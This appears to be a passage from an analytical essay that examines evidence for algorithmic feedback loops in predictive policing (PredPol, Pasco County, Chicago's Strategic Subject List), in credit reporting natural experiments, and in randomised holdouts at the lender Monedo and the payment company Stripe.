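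Isaac also objected to using raw counts, since the groups differ greatly in size. Black residents made up 3.4% of Foothill's population and over 35% of Southwest's. He converted the arrests into rates per 100,000 residents and repeated the tests. Inside the boxes, the Black arrest rate was 122% higher on the algorithm's days in Southwest and roughly three times as high in Foothill. The overall rise for Black residents was now statistically significant ($p = 0.0003$), while the changes for Latino and white residents were not. Outside the boxes, white arrest rates fell on the algorithm's days, by more than 35% in Southwest.

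Converting the counts to rates can't do what Isaac needs, and it makes the result look far more certain than it is. The same people live in a division on both kinds of day, so dividing both counts by the same population leaves the ratio between them unchanged. His dissertation gives the same 122% for the raw counts in Southwest. The conversion does change the size of the numbers that go into the test. In a group of 6,000 residents, one arrest is a rate of about 17 per 100,000, and a test designed for counts treats it as 17 separate arrests.

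So the original test is the better guide, but Isaac is right that its failure to find a difference doesn't prove the software was neutral. Arrests of Black residents rose inside the boxes in all three divisions, though arrests of the other groups mostly rose too. It is unclear whether Black arrests rose by more than chance would explain, and the trial may have been too small to tell.

Isaac then used the city's public data from 2010 to 2018 to compare arrests before and after the software was introduced. He sorted the census areas in each division into four groups by how much crime people had reported there beforehand. In the highest-crime areas of Southwest, the monthly Black arrest rate rose by 38% and the Latino rate by 45%, while the white rate fell. He concluded that the software amplified arrests in places with the most recorded crime.

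However, Black and Latino arrest rates in Southwest rose by at least 20% in all four groups of areas, including the one with the least past crime, where the software would seldom have sent officers. Something else was probably pushing arrests up across the division. Comparing Southwest with divisions that didn't have the software might have shown how much of the rise the software could account for, but Isaac didn't do this.

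### Last digits

A forecasting system could also change police records without changing where officers patrolled, if it put them under pressure to produce good numbers. There was a precedent in Los Angeles, where a newspaper investigation cited by Isaac found that the LAPD had downgraded more than 14,000 violent crimes to lesser offences since 2005, under a management system that judged commanders by their crime statistics.

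To find out whether PredPol encouraged something similar, Isaac borrowed a test from election monitoring. The last digits of large, honest counts should be spread evenly from 0 to 9, whereas people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. He applied the test to property crime counts in the LAPD's small reporting districts. During the trial, two months in Foothill and one in Southwest deviated significantly from an even spread, and none did in North Hollywood. In North Hollywood the deviation grew after the trial. Isaac describes that trend as significant at the 5% level, but the estimate is 1.9 times its standard error, which falls just short.

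A more basic problem with the test is that small counts produce an excess of low digits even without tampering. The file contains about 1.7 million crimes over a little more than eight years, spread over 1,135 reporting districts. That is about 15 crimes a month in each district, and only some of them are property crimes. Many of the monthly counts must therefore have been below ten, where the last digit is the count itself. In Foothill, the digits 1, 2 and 3 made up over half the total, which is roughly what one would expect from an untampered record of a fairly quiet district.

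### The leaked forecasts

Outsiders first saw PredPol's forecasts in bulk because of a security lapse. Gizmodo, a technology news outlet, found a page on the LAPD's public website that linked to a cloud storage site the company had left without a password. The Markup and Gizmodo downloaded the files in June 2020 and again in January 2021, and published their analysis in December 2021. They kept only American cities and counties with at least six months of data, and excluded forecasts from periods when a force wasn't using the software. That left more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 jurisdictions, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

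The forecasts were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that people in those places were reporting more crime. No one can tell from the forecasts alone whether he was right or whether earlier patrols had inflated the records, because both would produce the same map.

The journalists therefore filed more than 100 public records requests to find out what the police had done with the forecasts. Eleven departments supplied usable arrest data. In the areas the software had picked out, arrest rates were the same on days with and without a prediction. This is close to the comparison missing from the Los Angeles paper because it covers the same places with and without a current prediction, but the days with predictions were not chosen at random. The result is evidence that the forecasts did not have a large immediate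 effect on arrests.

But officers may never have gone to the predicted locations. PredPol called the time officers spent in its boxes "dosage", and its software recorded it. Almost every department refused to release these logs, and many said they had lost access when they stopped using the product. Portage, Michigan, released two days' worth out of nearly three years. The logs from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to less than 2% of the predictions, but nobody outside the department knows how many visits went unlogged. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers had spent less than a minute at most locations and over an hour at some. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, told The Markup that they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers.

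A department that ignores its forecasts can't be in a loop driven by them. Its officers may still keep returning to the same neighbourhoods out of habit, and what they record there may reinforce the habit. In all eleven departments, the most heavily targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could software that merely reproduced what the police already believed.

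On the third link, the leaked forecasts included nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey, despite the company's assurances about drug crime. MacDonald told The Markup that the company advises clients to leave out offences that depend on officers' discretion, but that clients make their own decisions. At least one police force therefore used the product to forecast offences that police mostly discover themselves, the kind that drove the feedback in the simulations. Piscataway's police chief dismissed the software as "a useless tool", and it is unknown whether officers there acted on the drug forecasts.

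Nobody has shown that PredPol produced a self-reinforcing loop in any city, although it is the best-known example of a deployed algorithm said to have done so. Outside the Los Angeles trial, there is little evidence that officers followed the forecasts, and no study has shown that patrols sent by the software changed the records it later used. There may still have been a loop, but the company and its clients kept the visit logs and later forecasts that could show one.

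It also means that PredPol strictly has no detection delay, because the delay would end at the first evidence of a complete loop, and there is none. The LAPD began the trial in November 2011. The Oakland simulation came out almost five years later, and the first independent analysis of real forecasts came out ten years after the trial began.

### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored people instead of places. Its algorithm was so simple that a lawyer who sued the office later called it "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". The records of what deputies did with it are much better than any available for PredPol.

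*Targeted*, by the Tampa Bay Times reporters McGrory and Bedi (2020), described how the scoring worked. People got points for being a suspect and each time police arrested them, even if the charges were later dropped. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of high scorers, from which analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders". Deputies then visited them at home repeatedly. They made more than 12,500 such visits between September 2015 and the summer of 2020, according to dispatch logs. In those five years the wider programme targeted almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of whom was under 18.

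The evidence for the first link, from output to action, is therefore about as strong as it could be. Deputies had instructions in the manual to visit the people on the list, the logs show that they did, and in body-camera footage they tell families that the list is why they have come. One told a teenager's mother that her son would keep getting checks because he was "still labeled in our system as a prolific offender".

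Good evidence supports the second link too. Deputies entered notes into the system on the people they visited and on those people's relatives and friends. Some visits ended in arrests. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal on one of the teams that made the visits, told McGrory and Bedi that his team looked for reasons to arrest people. Once, when two teenagers refused to come out of a house, the deputies arrested Robert Jones, the father of one of them. They arrested him twice more over roughly the next three months. The charges from the first and third arrests were dropped, but the scoring rule gave points for arrests even when charges were dropped.

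By that rule, a visit that led to an arrest would raise a person's score, and a higher score would make further visits more likely. McGrory and Bedi could not show this third link in practice, because they had the rule but no history of anyone's scores. Showing it would require finding people whom the office kept on the list, or added to it, because of points they had gained during checks.

In some cases, an old record was enough to keep police visits going, without any new data from the visits themselves. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies knocked on her door on New Year's Day 2018 and said the monitoring would go on for a "couple of years". The sheriff's office later said that she had 55 earlier charges and that a person might need periods without any criminal activity to come off the list.

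In replies excerpted in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, the office said that only the algorithm awarded points, but that analysts could remove people from its list and only "a handful" of those who met the scoring criteria received the label. This review could have broken a feedback loop if the analysts had discounted arrests that resulted from the checks themselves. It could just as easily have strengthened one, because the office said its analysts read hundreds of reports a day and talked regularly with deputies, so the people whom deputies visited most would have been the most familiar names. When asked for copies of the reviews, the office said that there were none in writing.

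The office also defended the programme by pointing to a 35.6% fall in property crime in its area between 2011 and 2019. The Tampa Bay Times found similar falls at the other large police agencies nearby, while violent crime per resident rose only in the sheriff's jurisdiction. The sheriff's office replied that some of those agencies used the same philosophy of policing, but four of the agencies denied using algorithms to pick out offenders. The office called Rodgers and other former employees disgruntled, and several of them were suing it. That is a reason for caution about Rodgers's account of the motives behind the checks, but the scoring rule and the number of checks come from the office's own manual and logs.

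McGrory and Bedi used no statistical test for feedback. They read thousands of pages of documents, watched hours of footage, interviewed more than 20 families and spent months obtaining the list of targets. The list didn't show when people were added, so the reporters used arrest records and interviews to work out who had been a minor at the time. They began in late 2019 and published on 3 September 2020. The sheriff's office dates its first list to around October 2015, just under five years before publication. The first evidence came at some point in the last year of that period, unless deputies' earlier concerns count as evidence. Rodgers says he raised concerns about the tactics while he still worked there, and that a supervisor threatened to demote him.

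According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, four residents sued the sheriff in March 2021. The federal court's *Order* (2024) records their claim that the programme ran from 2013 to 2022. The office announced in spring 2023 that it would end the programme, according to the news site FlaglerLive.

The case settled on 4 December 2024, just before trial. Wilson (2024), writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Case Closed*, reports that the sheriff admitted the checks had violated the Constitution by going beyond what the law lets an officer do at a private door, interfering with family relationships, and interfering with the plaintiffs' liberty without due process. The lawsuit also uncovered internal emails, including one in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

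The sheriff's office described the settlement differently, saying in a statement carried by FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* that paying $105,000 was "strictly a financial decision" and that a court had found its written policies constitutional. The settlement does not address whether the checks fed into the scores, but it strengthens the evidence for the first link because the sheriff conceded what had happened at the plaintiffs' homes.

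Southern Legal Counsel, a law firm that led a separate case, reports that a Florida appeal court found that the sheriff's office broke public-records law by withholding other documents about the programme.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police also scored individuals, with a more sophisticated model and a much larger list. From 2012, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built a series of models for the department that estimated who was likely to shoot someone or be shot within the next 18 months. The first five versions were called the Strategic Subject List. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General examined the last version of the list and its successor, using the department's data, arrest reports, directives and interviews. It published its findings on 23 January 2020 as *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models*.

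The models scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not the arrest led to a conviction. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the department had no identifying number for victims. The inputs to version 5 included weapons arrests, drug arrests and gang affiliation, all of which depend partly on whom the police choose to stop and investigate.

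A feedback loop was clearly possible. The department's directives let commanders use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. The score also helped decide who received a "custom notification", which was supposed to connect people with social services but could also expose them to harsher charges if police arrested them again. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into their arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. A new arrest could change a person's later score, but a score written in a report would not have done so by itself, because the model's listed inputs don't include the text of arrest reports.

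It is less clear how far officers acted on the scores. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated version 1. According to Isaac's summary of the results, the list had no measurable effect on homicides, and officers seldom used it to protect anyone but often used it to find leads in unsolved shootings. Searching the list for suspects could plausibly have led to more arrests of people already on it. Less is known about how officers used the later versions. One district commander told the inspector general that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and a police intelligence officer believed all of them were, but the department's own data listed 16.3% as gang members.

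However, the third link was missing for much of the time the list was in use, because the department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. During those 29 months, new arrests didn't change anyone's score. People with high scores kept them even if they stayed out of trouble, and people arrested for the first time had no score. Arrests therefore couldn't have created a loop through the scores in that period, and a study that assumed regular updates would have got the mechanism wrong.

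The replacement model, launched on 9 January 2019, presumably took in arrests from the frozen years all at once. It no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation, which removed two of the most likely routes for feedback. The department retired it on 1 November 2019.

The inspector general's review came almost eight years after the scores were first used. It documented how the scores could affect people and which records went into them, but didn't test whether using the scores had changed those records. RAND's evaluation could have started to examine that question much earlier. When it appeared in 2016, the department announced that it was already using version 5, and according to the Office of Inspector General, nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department couldn't easily have traced a feedback loop either, because it didn't have the algorithm. In August 2019, when it told the inspector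 general that it planned to shut the programme down, it still hadn't received the algorithm from the researchers who built it.

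## Natural experiments in credit records

Credit bureaus, which record whether people repay their debts, put a bad mark on a person's file after a missed payment or a bankruptcy. The mark lowers the person's credit score. Lenders may then charge more or refuse a loan, and employers and landlords who check credit files may reject the person. With less income and fewer ways to borrow, the person is more likely to miss another payment, which adds another mark.

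The last link of this suspected loop, from missed payments to later scores, is the easiest to establish. The most widely used score in the United States is FICO, named after the company that sells it. Payment history makes up about 35% of the score for the general population, according to FICO's *How Are Credit Line Decreases Impacting Consumer Credit Risk?* (2009), so a new missed payment affects later scores even if nobody retrains the model. Establishing the other two links requires evidence that marks and scores change how lenders and employers treat people, and that this treatment causes missed payments.

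Comparing people with good and bad credit records can't show whether a bad mark itself leads to more missed payments. People with bad marks do miss more payments later, but they usually got the marks because of something like illness, divorce or a lost job, and that trouble may outlast the mark.

Researchers can measure the effect of a mark on a credit record by studying laws that erase marks on a fixed date. The date doesn't depend on whether the borrower has recovered, so a sudden change around it is probably an effect of erasing the mark. Missed payments should fall if marks trap people in a loop, but rise if marks are useful warnings, because lenders would lend too much without them.

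### Credit and defaults after a mark disappears

American law requires credit bureaus to drop a bankruptcy from a person's report after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) used this deadline to study about 44,000 people who had been through the most common kind of personal bankruptcy. The data were credit reports from the bureau Experian, covering July 1994 to September 1997. Musto compared the change in people's scores in the year their bankruptcy disappeared with the change in other past bankrupts' scores in years when theirs stayed on file.

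People whose records were otherwise good gained the most. Those who had ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of all scores moved past another 19% of the population. Card limits in the best-scoring group rose by about $1,800 more than the usual trend. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, presumably because their files contained plenty of other negative information. This is strong evidence for the first link, since lenders offered more credit to people whose circumstances had not suddenly changed.

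But the deletion didn't make them better payers. The gain in scores disappeared within about a year, and by 18 months after the deletion their scores were lower than expected from their starting scores. By September 1997 they owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a debt. A self-reinforcing loop would have produced the opposite result. Musto concludes that removing the information led to excessive credit and, in time, to more default.

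This conclusion rests on a weaker comparison than the first result. To measure later defaults, Musto compared past bankrupts with people who had no bankruptcy on file but had the same starting score and the same record of late payments. The two groups may have differed in ways the score didn't capture, so their default rates could have diverged even if the bankruptcy had stayed on file. The fall in scores is also partly mechanical, because applying for or accepting new credit lowers a FICO score. A second set of monthly reports, which shows the timing of the fall, includes only 96 people whose bankruptcy was removed from their file.

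*The value of a good credit reputation* provides better evidence for the same pattern, from Chile. A lender there offered smaller instalments to customers in default. Customers who owed more than an arbitrary cutoff were also offered a clean public record, so researchers could compare people just above and just below it. The people with clean records borrowed more from other banks and defaulted more.

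One reason may be that people use most of the credit they get. In 2017 American bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies from consumer credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that card limits and card debt both rose by 6% for people who had a record deleted. A loan can get someone through a bad month, but it also adds to their bills in later months. If the second effect is stronger, the feedback through credit is self-negating, because a bad mark reduces borrowing, which in turn reduces missed payments.

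These findings don't rule out a feedback loop in the first years after a default. The largest gains Musto found went to people who had stayed out of serious credit trouble for most of a decade, the group least likely to have been trapped by their records.

### Jobs and housing

A feedback loop could also involve employment, if someone who loses a job misses payments and the resulting mark on their credit record makes it harder to find another. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) used a change in Swedish practice to test whether such marks make it harder to find work.

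Sweden erases each record of a missed payment after three years. Until 2003 the credit registry erased these records only on 31 December of the third year. From October 2003 it deleted each one exactly three years after registration, mainly because of a computer upgrade. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 kept the record until the end of September 2003, about three years and eight months. Someone who defaulted in February 2001 kept it for exactly three years. Neither could have planned for this, since the government announced the change only in 2003.

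Bos and colleagues compared the gap between people who defaulted early and late in 2001 with the same gap in 2000, both before and after the marks disappeared. Late defaulters kept their marks for about three years in both groups, so including them helped separate the effect of the mark from changes in the economy, which a simple comparison of the two years would have mixed together. Among people who defaulted in 2000, early defaulters kept their marks for about six months beyond three years and late defaulters for about half a month. Among those who defaulted in 2001, nobody's mark lasted longer than three years. The comparison therefore measures the effect of losing a mark about five and a half months sooner.

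The sample was 15,232 people who had borrowed from pawnbrokers, a group with low pay and unstable work. Only 43% had a job for the full year before their marks disappeared. In the 2016 working paper, losing the mark sooner raised that share by 2.8 percentage points in the year of deletion and annual wages by about $480. Scaled to a full year, the wage estimate implies that keeping a mark one year longer lowers wages by about $1,000. The 2018 version's abstract reports a smaller effect on employment, about 3 percentage points for a full extra year.

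The effect on borrowing was only about a quarter of the effect on wages, which suggests that employers were reacting to the mark itself. Another result supports this. Swedish employers can see whether a person has any marks but not how many, while banks can see the number. Erasing the marks helped people find work whether they'd had few or many, but increased borrowing only for people who'd had many. People also moved more often after their marks disappeared, possibly because landlords had been turning them away, but Bos and colleagues calculate that moving can explain at most a quarter of the effect on employment.

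There is good evidence that a mark on a credit record can leave someone without a job. But the main outcomes were work, pay and borrowing, which don't show whether people who found work sooner then missed fewer payments. That's plausible, since people who lose their jobs are thought to default more often. Swedish employers don't see the credit score, so a loop here would run through the record and the employer's reaction to it, with no algorithm needed.

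In the United States, by contrast, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* uses tax records to study what happens when bankruptcy marks are removed, and finds large increases in credit limits but a "precise zero effect" on employment and earnings. Among people who are otherwise similar in basic respects, a hidden bankruptcy strongly predicts trouble with credit but not how they do at work.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The American marks were bankruptcies from 7 to 10 years earlier, while the Swedish ones were three or four years old and could be for any missed payment. The Swedish pawnshop borrowers also had fewer ways to convince an employer that they were reliable. A feedback loop through employment may exist for people at the edge of the labour market with fairly recent marks, but the American result is a good reason not to assume it exists for everyone with a bad record.

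### A bad rating by chance

Erasing an old bad mark may not have the reverse effect of adding a new one. The ideal experiment would give people bad marks at random, and a banking rule in Peru came close to doing that. *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) studied the rule using the banking regulator's monthly loan records for 2001 to 2011.

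Peruvian banks rate each customer from 0 for normal to 4 for loss, depending on how late the payments are. If a bank that holds at least 20% of a customer's debt gives a worse rating than the other banks, they must match it. Many Peruvians had debts in both soles and dollars, so a change in the exchange rate could raise a bad loan's share of a customer's debt to 20% or more.

Suppose someone owes 8,100 soles on a good loan and the equivalent of 1,900 soles, or 19% of the total, on a bad dollar loan. If the dollar rises by 10%, the bad loan grows to 2,090 soles, or 20.5% of the total, and the other bank must downgrade the customer even though the customer has done nothing new. If the bad loan had been in soles and the good one in dollars, the bad loan's share would have fallen to 17.6%.

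Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers whose bad loans ended up just above 20% with those just below. The two groups were alike in debt, number of banks and other traits they checked. These are the differences afterwards:

| Outcome for borrowers just above the line | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan balance, if still in the banking system | no change | −32% | −37% |
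| Left the consumer loan market | no change | +2.1 points | +3.7 points |
| Had a loan in court collection | +1.2 points (not significant) | +2.2 points (not significant) | +2.7 points |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a complete loop. A downgrade that reflected no new information about the borrower led to less borrowing, and by the third year more of the affected people had a debt so late that a bank had gone to court over it. Under the Peruvian rules, late payment leads to a bad rating, which would be the third link in the loop.

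However, the evidence gets weaker with each step. The rise in court collection falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The ratings were clearly worse for only about five months, and there was no sign of a difference two or three years later, when a loop should have made them worse again. This may be because some of the worst-hit borrowers had left the market and, without loans, no longer had ratings, or because the loop never closed.

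The borrowers' own reactions also worked against a loop. Among people who already had a loan in court collection, those with the unlucky downgrade were 12.4 points more likely to pay off such a loan within a year. But they were 5.5 points more likely to have a different loan go into collection in the same year, perhaps because they moved money from one debt to another. That increase came before borrowing had fallen, so a loss of credit doesn't easily explain it.

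The size of the fall in borrowing is also more doubtful than its direction. People repay and borrow during the month, so being just above the line on the exchange-rate calculation raised the chance that a loan actually exceeded 20% by only about 13 percentage points in the main analysis. It's surprising that such a small increase would cut borrowing by a third across the whole group.

Garmaise and Natividad could not see loan applications, so they could not tell whether banks refused these people or the people stopped applying. The banks had enough information to work out that the downgrade was bad luck, but they may not have found it worth the effort. An automated rule that penalises any low rating would have had the same result.

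### Borrowers who had no mark

Erasing negative marks from credit records also affects people who never had any, because lenders can no longer tell the two groups apart. In February 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The law covered about 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. The bureaus continued to report new defaults.

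Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, studied the deletion using data on every bank borrower in the country. They didn't have the banks' own scoring models, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict defaults, once with the deleted records and once without. The difference between the two sets of predictions showed which borrowers would look safer to a bank after the deletion and which would look riskier.

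People who now looked safer borrowed an estimated 11.8% more than they would have otherwise, and people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. These estimates use borrowers whose predicted risk had barely changed as a comparison group. The riskier-looking group was much larger, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Most people in it had clean records but otherwise resembled people who had defaulted, and they tended to be poor. Around the same time, the median interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to almost 35% within a year, while rates on large loans didn't change.

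This is good evidence for the first link, because lending changed in line with the predictions. If more expensive credit causes missed payments, a policy meant to free some people from a loop could have started one for others. Liberman and colleagues focus on borrowing rather than on whether the people who lost credit went on to default more.

Three years after the deletion, the number of people with a reported default was nearly back to its old level. This is only weak evidence against the theory that marks keep people in default, under which deleting them should have had a lasting effect. The count has no comparison group, and it includes people who defaulted for the first time after the deletion.

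### Card limits and the utilisation ratio

A credit score can also fall when the borrower has done nothing. About 30% of a FICO score depends on what the borrower owes, including the utilisation ratio, which is their card balances divided by their card limits. Someone who owes $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit has a ratio of 40%. If the bank cuts the limit to $5,000, the ratio becomes 80%. The credit report contains only the latest limit, so this person looks the same as someone who recently ran up a $4,000 balance on a card with a $5,000 limit.

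People who use at least 70% of their available credit are 20 to 50 times more likely to fall behind on a debt within two years than people who use less than 10%, according to FICO (2009). But most people in the high-use group probably borrowed heavily, so the figure may exaggerate the risk for someone who is in that group only because their bank cut their limit.

In the suspected loop, a second lender sees the lower score and cuts its own limit, which raises the ratio again. This is a feature loop in the classification by Pagan and colleagues, because only the measured trait has to change. It could run much faster than a loop that depends on missed payments.

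The feedback loop had many chances to start during the financial crisis. FICO estimated that lenders reduced the available credit of 33 million American cardholders between October 2008 and April 2009, compared with 25 million in the previous six months. About 24 million of the 33 million had no new late payment or other warning sign in their credit reports.

FICO followed the scores of those 24 million people. Scores fell for 8.5 million of them, usually by well under 20 points, and rose for 12 million. Only 7% dropped into a score band where borrowers typically pay higher interest, while 12% moved up a band. One likely reason is that lenders mostly cut credit that people weren't using. The group had a median score of 760 out of 850, and its average utilisation ratio rose only from 22% to 24%.

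These averages are a poor guide to what happens to someone with a $4,000 balance and a halved limit. FICO also ran a simulation that cut everyone's card limits by up to half and left the rest of their records unchanged. More than half of the scores didn't change, but about 13% of people lost at least 20 points. The largest losses were in the middle of the score range and among people with short credit histories. FICO notes that a jump in utilisation from 45% to 90% would make someone look close to "maxed out" and probably cause a larger drop. VantageScore's *Bankcard Changes* (2011), from a competing score maker, puts the average drop from a 40% cut in a person's limit at 10 points.

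Both companies sell scores and had an interest in finding that the scores worked well. Still, FICO's simulation is direct evidence because the company ran its own formula on real credit reports. FICO also published its results quickly, in August 2009, four months after its data ended. The first working paper on Chile's deletion came out more than five years after the law took effect. FICO already had the formula and access to the records, while the outside researchers had to obtain records from others.

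Regulators found it harder to tell why limits had fallen. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* found that about 8.5% of cardholders had a lower limit on at least one active card in December 2008 than in June 2007. This figure is lower than FICO's partly because it covers an earlier period and compares only two dates. The share was higher in poorer areas and among minority cardholders, but that comparison doesn't account for differences in how people used their cards or paid their bills.

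The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another American regulator, later found much deeper cuts in *Credit Card Line Decreases*, which examines the card on which each person has the highest balance. The median cut was about 75%, which often left people with less than $400 of available credit unless they had the best scores. *CFPB Issues Report Exploring Impact of Credit Card Line Decreases*, a summary of the research, reports that utilisation after the cuts was 94% for the typical borrower in most score groups, and that it rose from 37% to 78% for those with the best scores. These figures are close to the $4,000 example, which is therefore realistic for people whose most heavily used card is cut, even if it was unusual among the 24 million people FICO followed.

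FICO measured the effect on scores, but not whether a lower score then led another lender to cut a limit, or whether the loss of credit led to a missed payment. The loop would continue at full strength only if a drop of about 10 points led to another cut as deep as the first. That seems unlikely for most people, but more likely for someone whose score is just above a lender's cut-off, where a few points can change the decision.

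To test whether one lender's limit cut leads to another, researchers would need cuts that had little to do with the borrower's own risk. Credit reports don't give the reason for a cut, but some lenders' records do. The Federal Reserve Board found that two card issuers had considered which company held a customer's mortgage, and that this contributed to limit cuts for about 108,000 cardholders between November 2007 and November 2009. Those cuts depended partly on how well other people with the same mortgage lender had repaid their debts. Comparing these cardholders' later credit reports with those of similar customers who had other mortgage lenders could show whether the cuts led other lenders to cut limits too.

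## Randomised holdouts in lending, payments and social feeds

Sudden exchange-rate changes and laws that erase bad marks from credit records have let researchers compare similar borrowers whom lenders treated differently. A company that runs its own algorithm can exempt a random group, called a holdout, from the algorithm's decisions and compare it with the rest, without waiting for an outside event.

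Lenders have a particular need for holdouts because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan, a problem known as selective labels. If a scoring model wrongly rates seasonal workers as bad risks, the lender turns them away, so the next model's training data contain hardly any seasonal workers who repaid, and nothing corrects the mistake. Mistaken approvals are easier to correct because the borrowers default and the defaults go into the data. Payment companies that block suspected fraud have the same problem. Cardholders usually dispute fraudulent payments that go through, but a blocked payment leaves no record of whether it was legitimate.

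The remedy is to approve a small random share of cases regardless of their score. The outcomes of those the model would have refused show how often its refusals are wrong.

### Loans approved at random

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2013 to 2019 from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Three of the five authors worked there at the time. Monedo's scoring model approved 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047. The company approved another 1,967 without scoring them, so that it would have a sample of everyone who applied.

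Of the random loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the loans the model had approved, 39% went bad. So the model was screening out some bad loans, but it was also turning away people who would have repaid. Monedo historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants (so the data set must leave out most of its rejections). At those approval rates, if 34% of all applicants repay and 61% of approved ones do, between 16% and 27% of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

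Most of those refusals are mistakes only in hindsight, because no lender would want to lend to a whole group in which three-quarters of the loans go bad. The lender would need a better model to pick out the good borrowers in that group, and a model trained only on approved borrowers is poorly suited to the task.

Lenders normally test a new model on past customers, whom an earlier model approved. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that approves applicants, watches who repays, retrains its model and repeats this 500 times. When they tested the model on approved customers, about 1.4% of the loans it rated safest went bad. On a random sample of all applicants, the figure was about 21%. The figures differ so much because it is much easier to pick the safest third of people who have already passed a filter than the safest third of everyone who applies.

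In the simulated loop, the model slowly improved as the lender collected more data, but the bad rate among the loans it would approve stayed about six percentage points higher, on average, than for a model trained on every applicant's outcome. This fits the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, in which errors from this kind of loop persisted without growing.

On Monedo's real data, the standard test's errors were smaller but still large enough to matter. Its estimate of the bad rate was typically off by 3.6 percentage points, when the true rate was about 24%. It did worse at estimating how well a model ranks borrowers, commonly measured as the chance that the model rates a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. The true value was about 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5, and the estimates were typically off by 0.12.

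The random loans also let Kozodoi and colleagues compare ways of handling rejected applicants. A popular shortcut is to assume that all rejected applicants would have defaulted, which trains the new model to treat the old model's rejections as defaults. With that assumption, 31.4% of the loans the new model would approve went bad, compared with 23.9% when the researchers left rejected applicants out. Their own, more complicated method estimates outcomes only for a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants. It lowered the figure to 22.1%, a modest gain on a problem they acknowledge is hard.

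The Monedo case is better evidence of a complete loop than any of the policing cases. Monedo's approvals were fully automatic, so the score decided who got a loan. The difference between 39% and 66% shows how much those decisions changed the repayment data. A model trained on the approved borrowers also gave more optimistic scores than one trained on the random sample, so the changed data led to different outputs. However, Kozodoi and colleagues studied repeated retraining only in the simulation and did not compare the successive models that Monedo used.

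They don't report what the random loans cost, but their assumptions about a typical small loan allow a rough estimate. On a $375 loan at 17.33% interest, the lender earns $65 if the borrower repays and loses $155 if the borrower defaults and the lender recovers half of what is due. Each random loan costs about $59 more than an ordinary one, or about $117,000 for the whole sample. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, since the same figures also imply that Monedo lost $21 on each of its ordinary loans.

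Against this, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that more accurate testing could raise the return by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. In that best case, the gain would cover the cost of the sample after about 5,500 loans. The gain comes from a statistical method that doesn't need random loans, but it took the random loans to show that the method worked.

### Payments released at random

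The payment company Stripe gives every card payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, who was a manager at Stripe, described a team that builds a fraud model at the end of 2013, puts it into use and builds another a year later with the same method. The second model does much worse, both in tests and in production. Manapat thought the drop was too large to be explained by criminals adapting, which is what people often suspect.

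His explanation was that the first model had changed the data by blocking a lot of fraud, which left the second model fewer examples to learn from. In the abstract of a 2015 talk with the same title, Manapat adds that the remaining examples come disproportionately from the kinds of fraud the old model missed, so the new model is biased towards those.

All three links are present here, but the loop may not be self-reinforcing. If the new model misses fraud that the old one blocked, that fraud will return to the data and the next model will learn to catch it again. The filter could swing between two sets of mistakes. Manapat gives no figures for the drop, so we have only an insider's account of it. If his dates are real and not just illustrative, the problem showed after about a year of use, and he was discussing it publicly by 2015. It was discovered far more quickly than in policing, mainly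 because retraining exposed it to the people who ran the system.

Stripe's solution was to let through a random fraction of the payments it would have blocked, 5% in the simplest version. To estimate what would have happened to the rest, each released payment counts as one divided by its probability of release. Let $R$ be the set of released payments, $p_i$ the probability that the filter would release payment $i$, and $g_i$ a number that is 1 if the payment turned out to be good and 0 if it was fraudulent. The estimated number of good payments among all those marked for blocking is

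$$\hat{G} = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{g_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose the filter marks 10,000 payments for blocking and releases 500 of them at random, so $p_i = 0.05$ for each. Of the 500, 100 prove good. Each one stands for 20 payments, so about 2,000 of the 10,000 were good, and the normal rule would have wrongly blocked them. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate is about 1,650 to 2,350.

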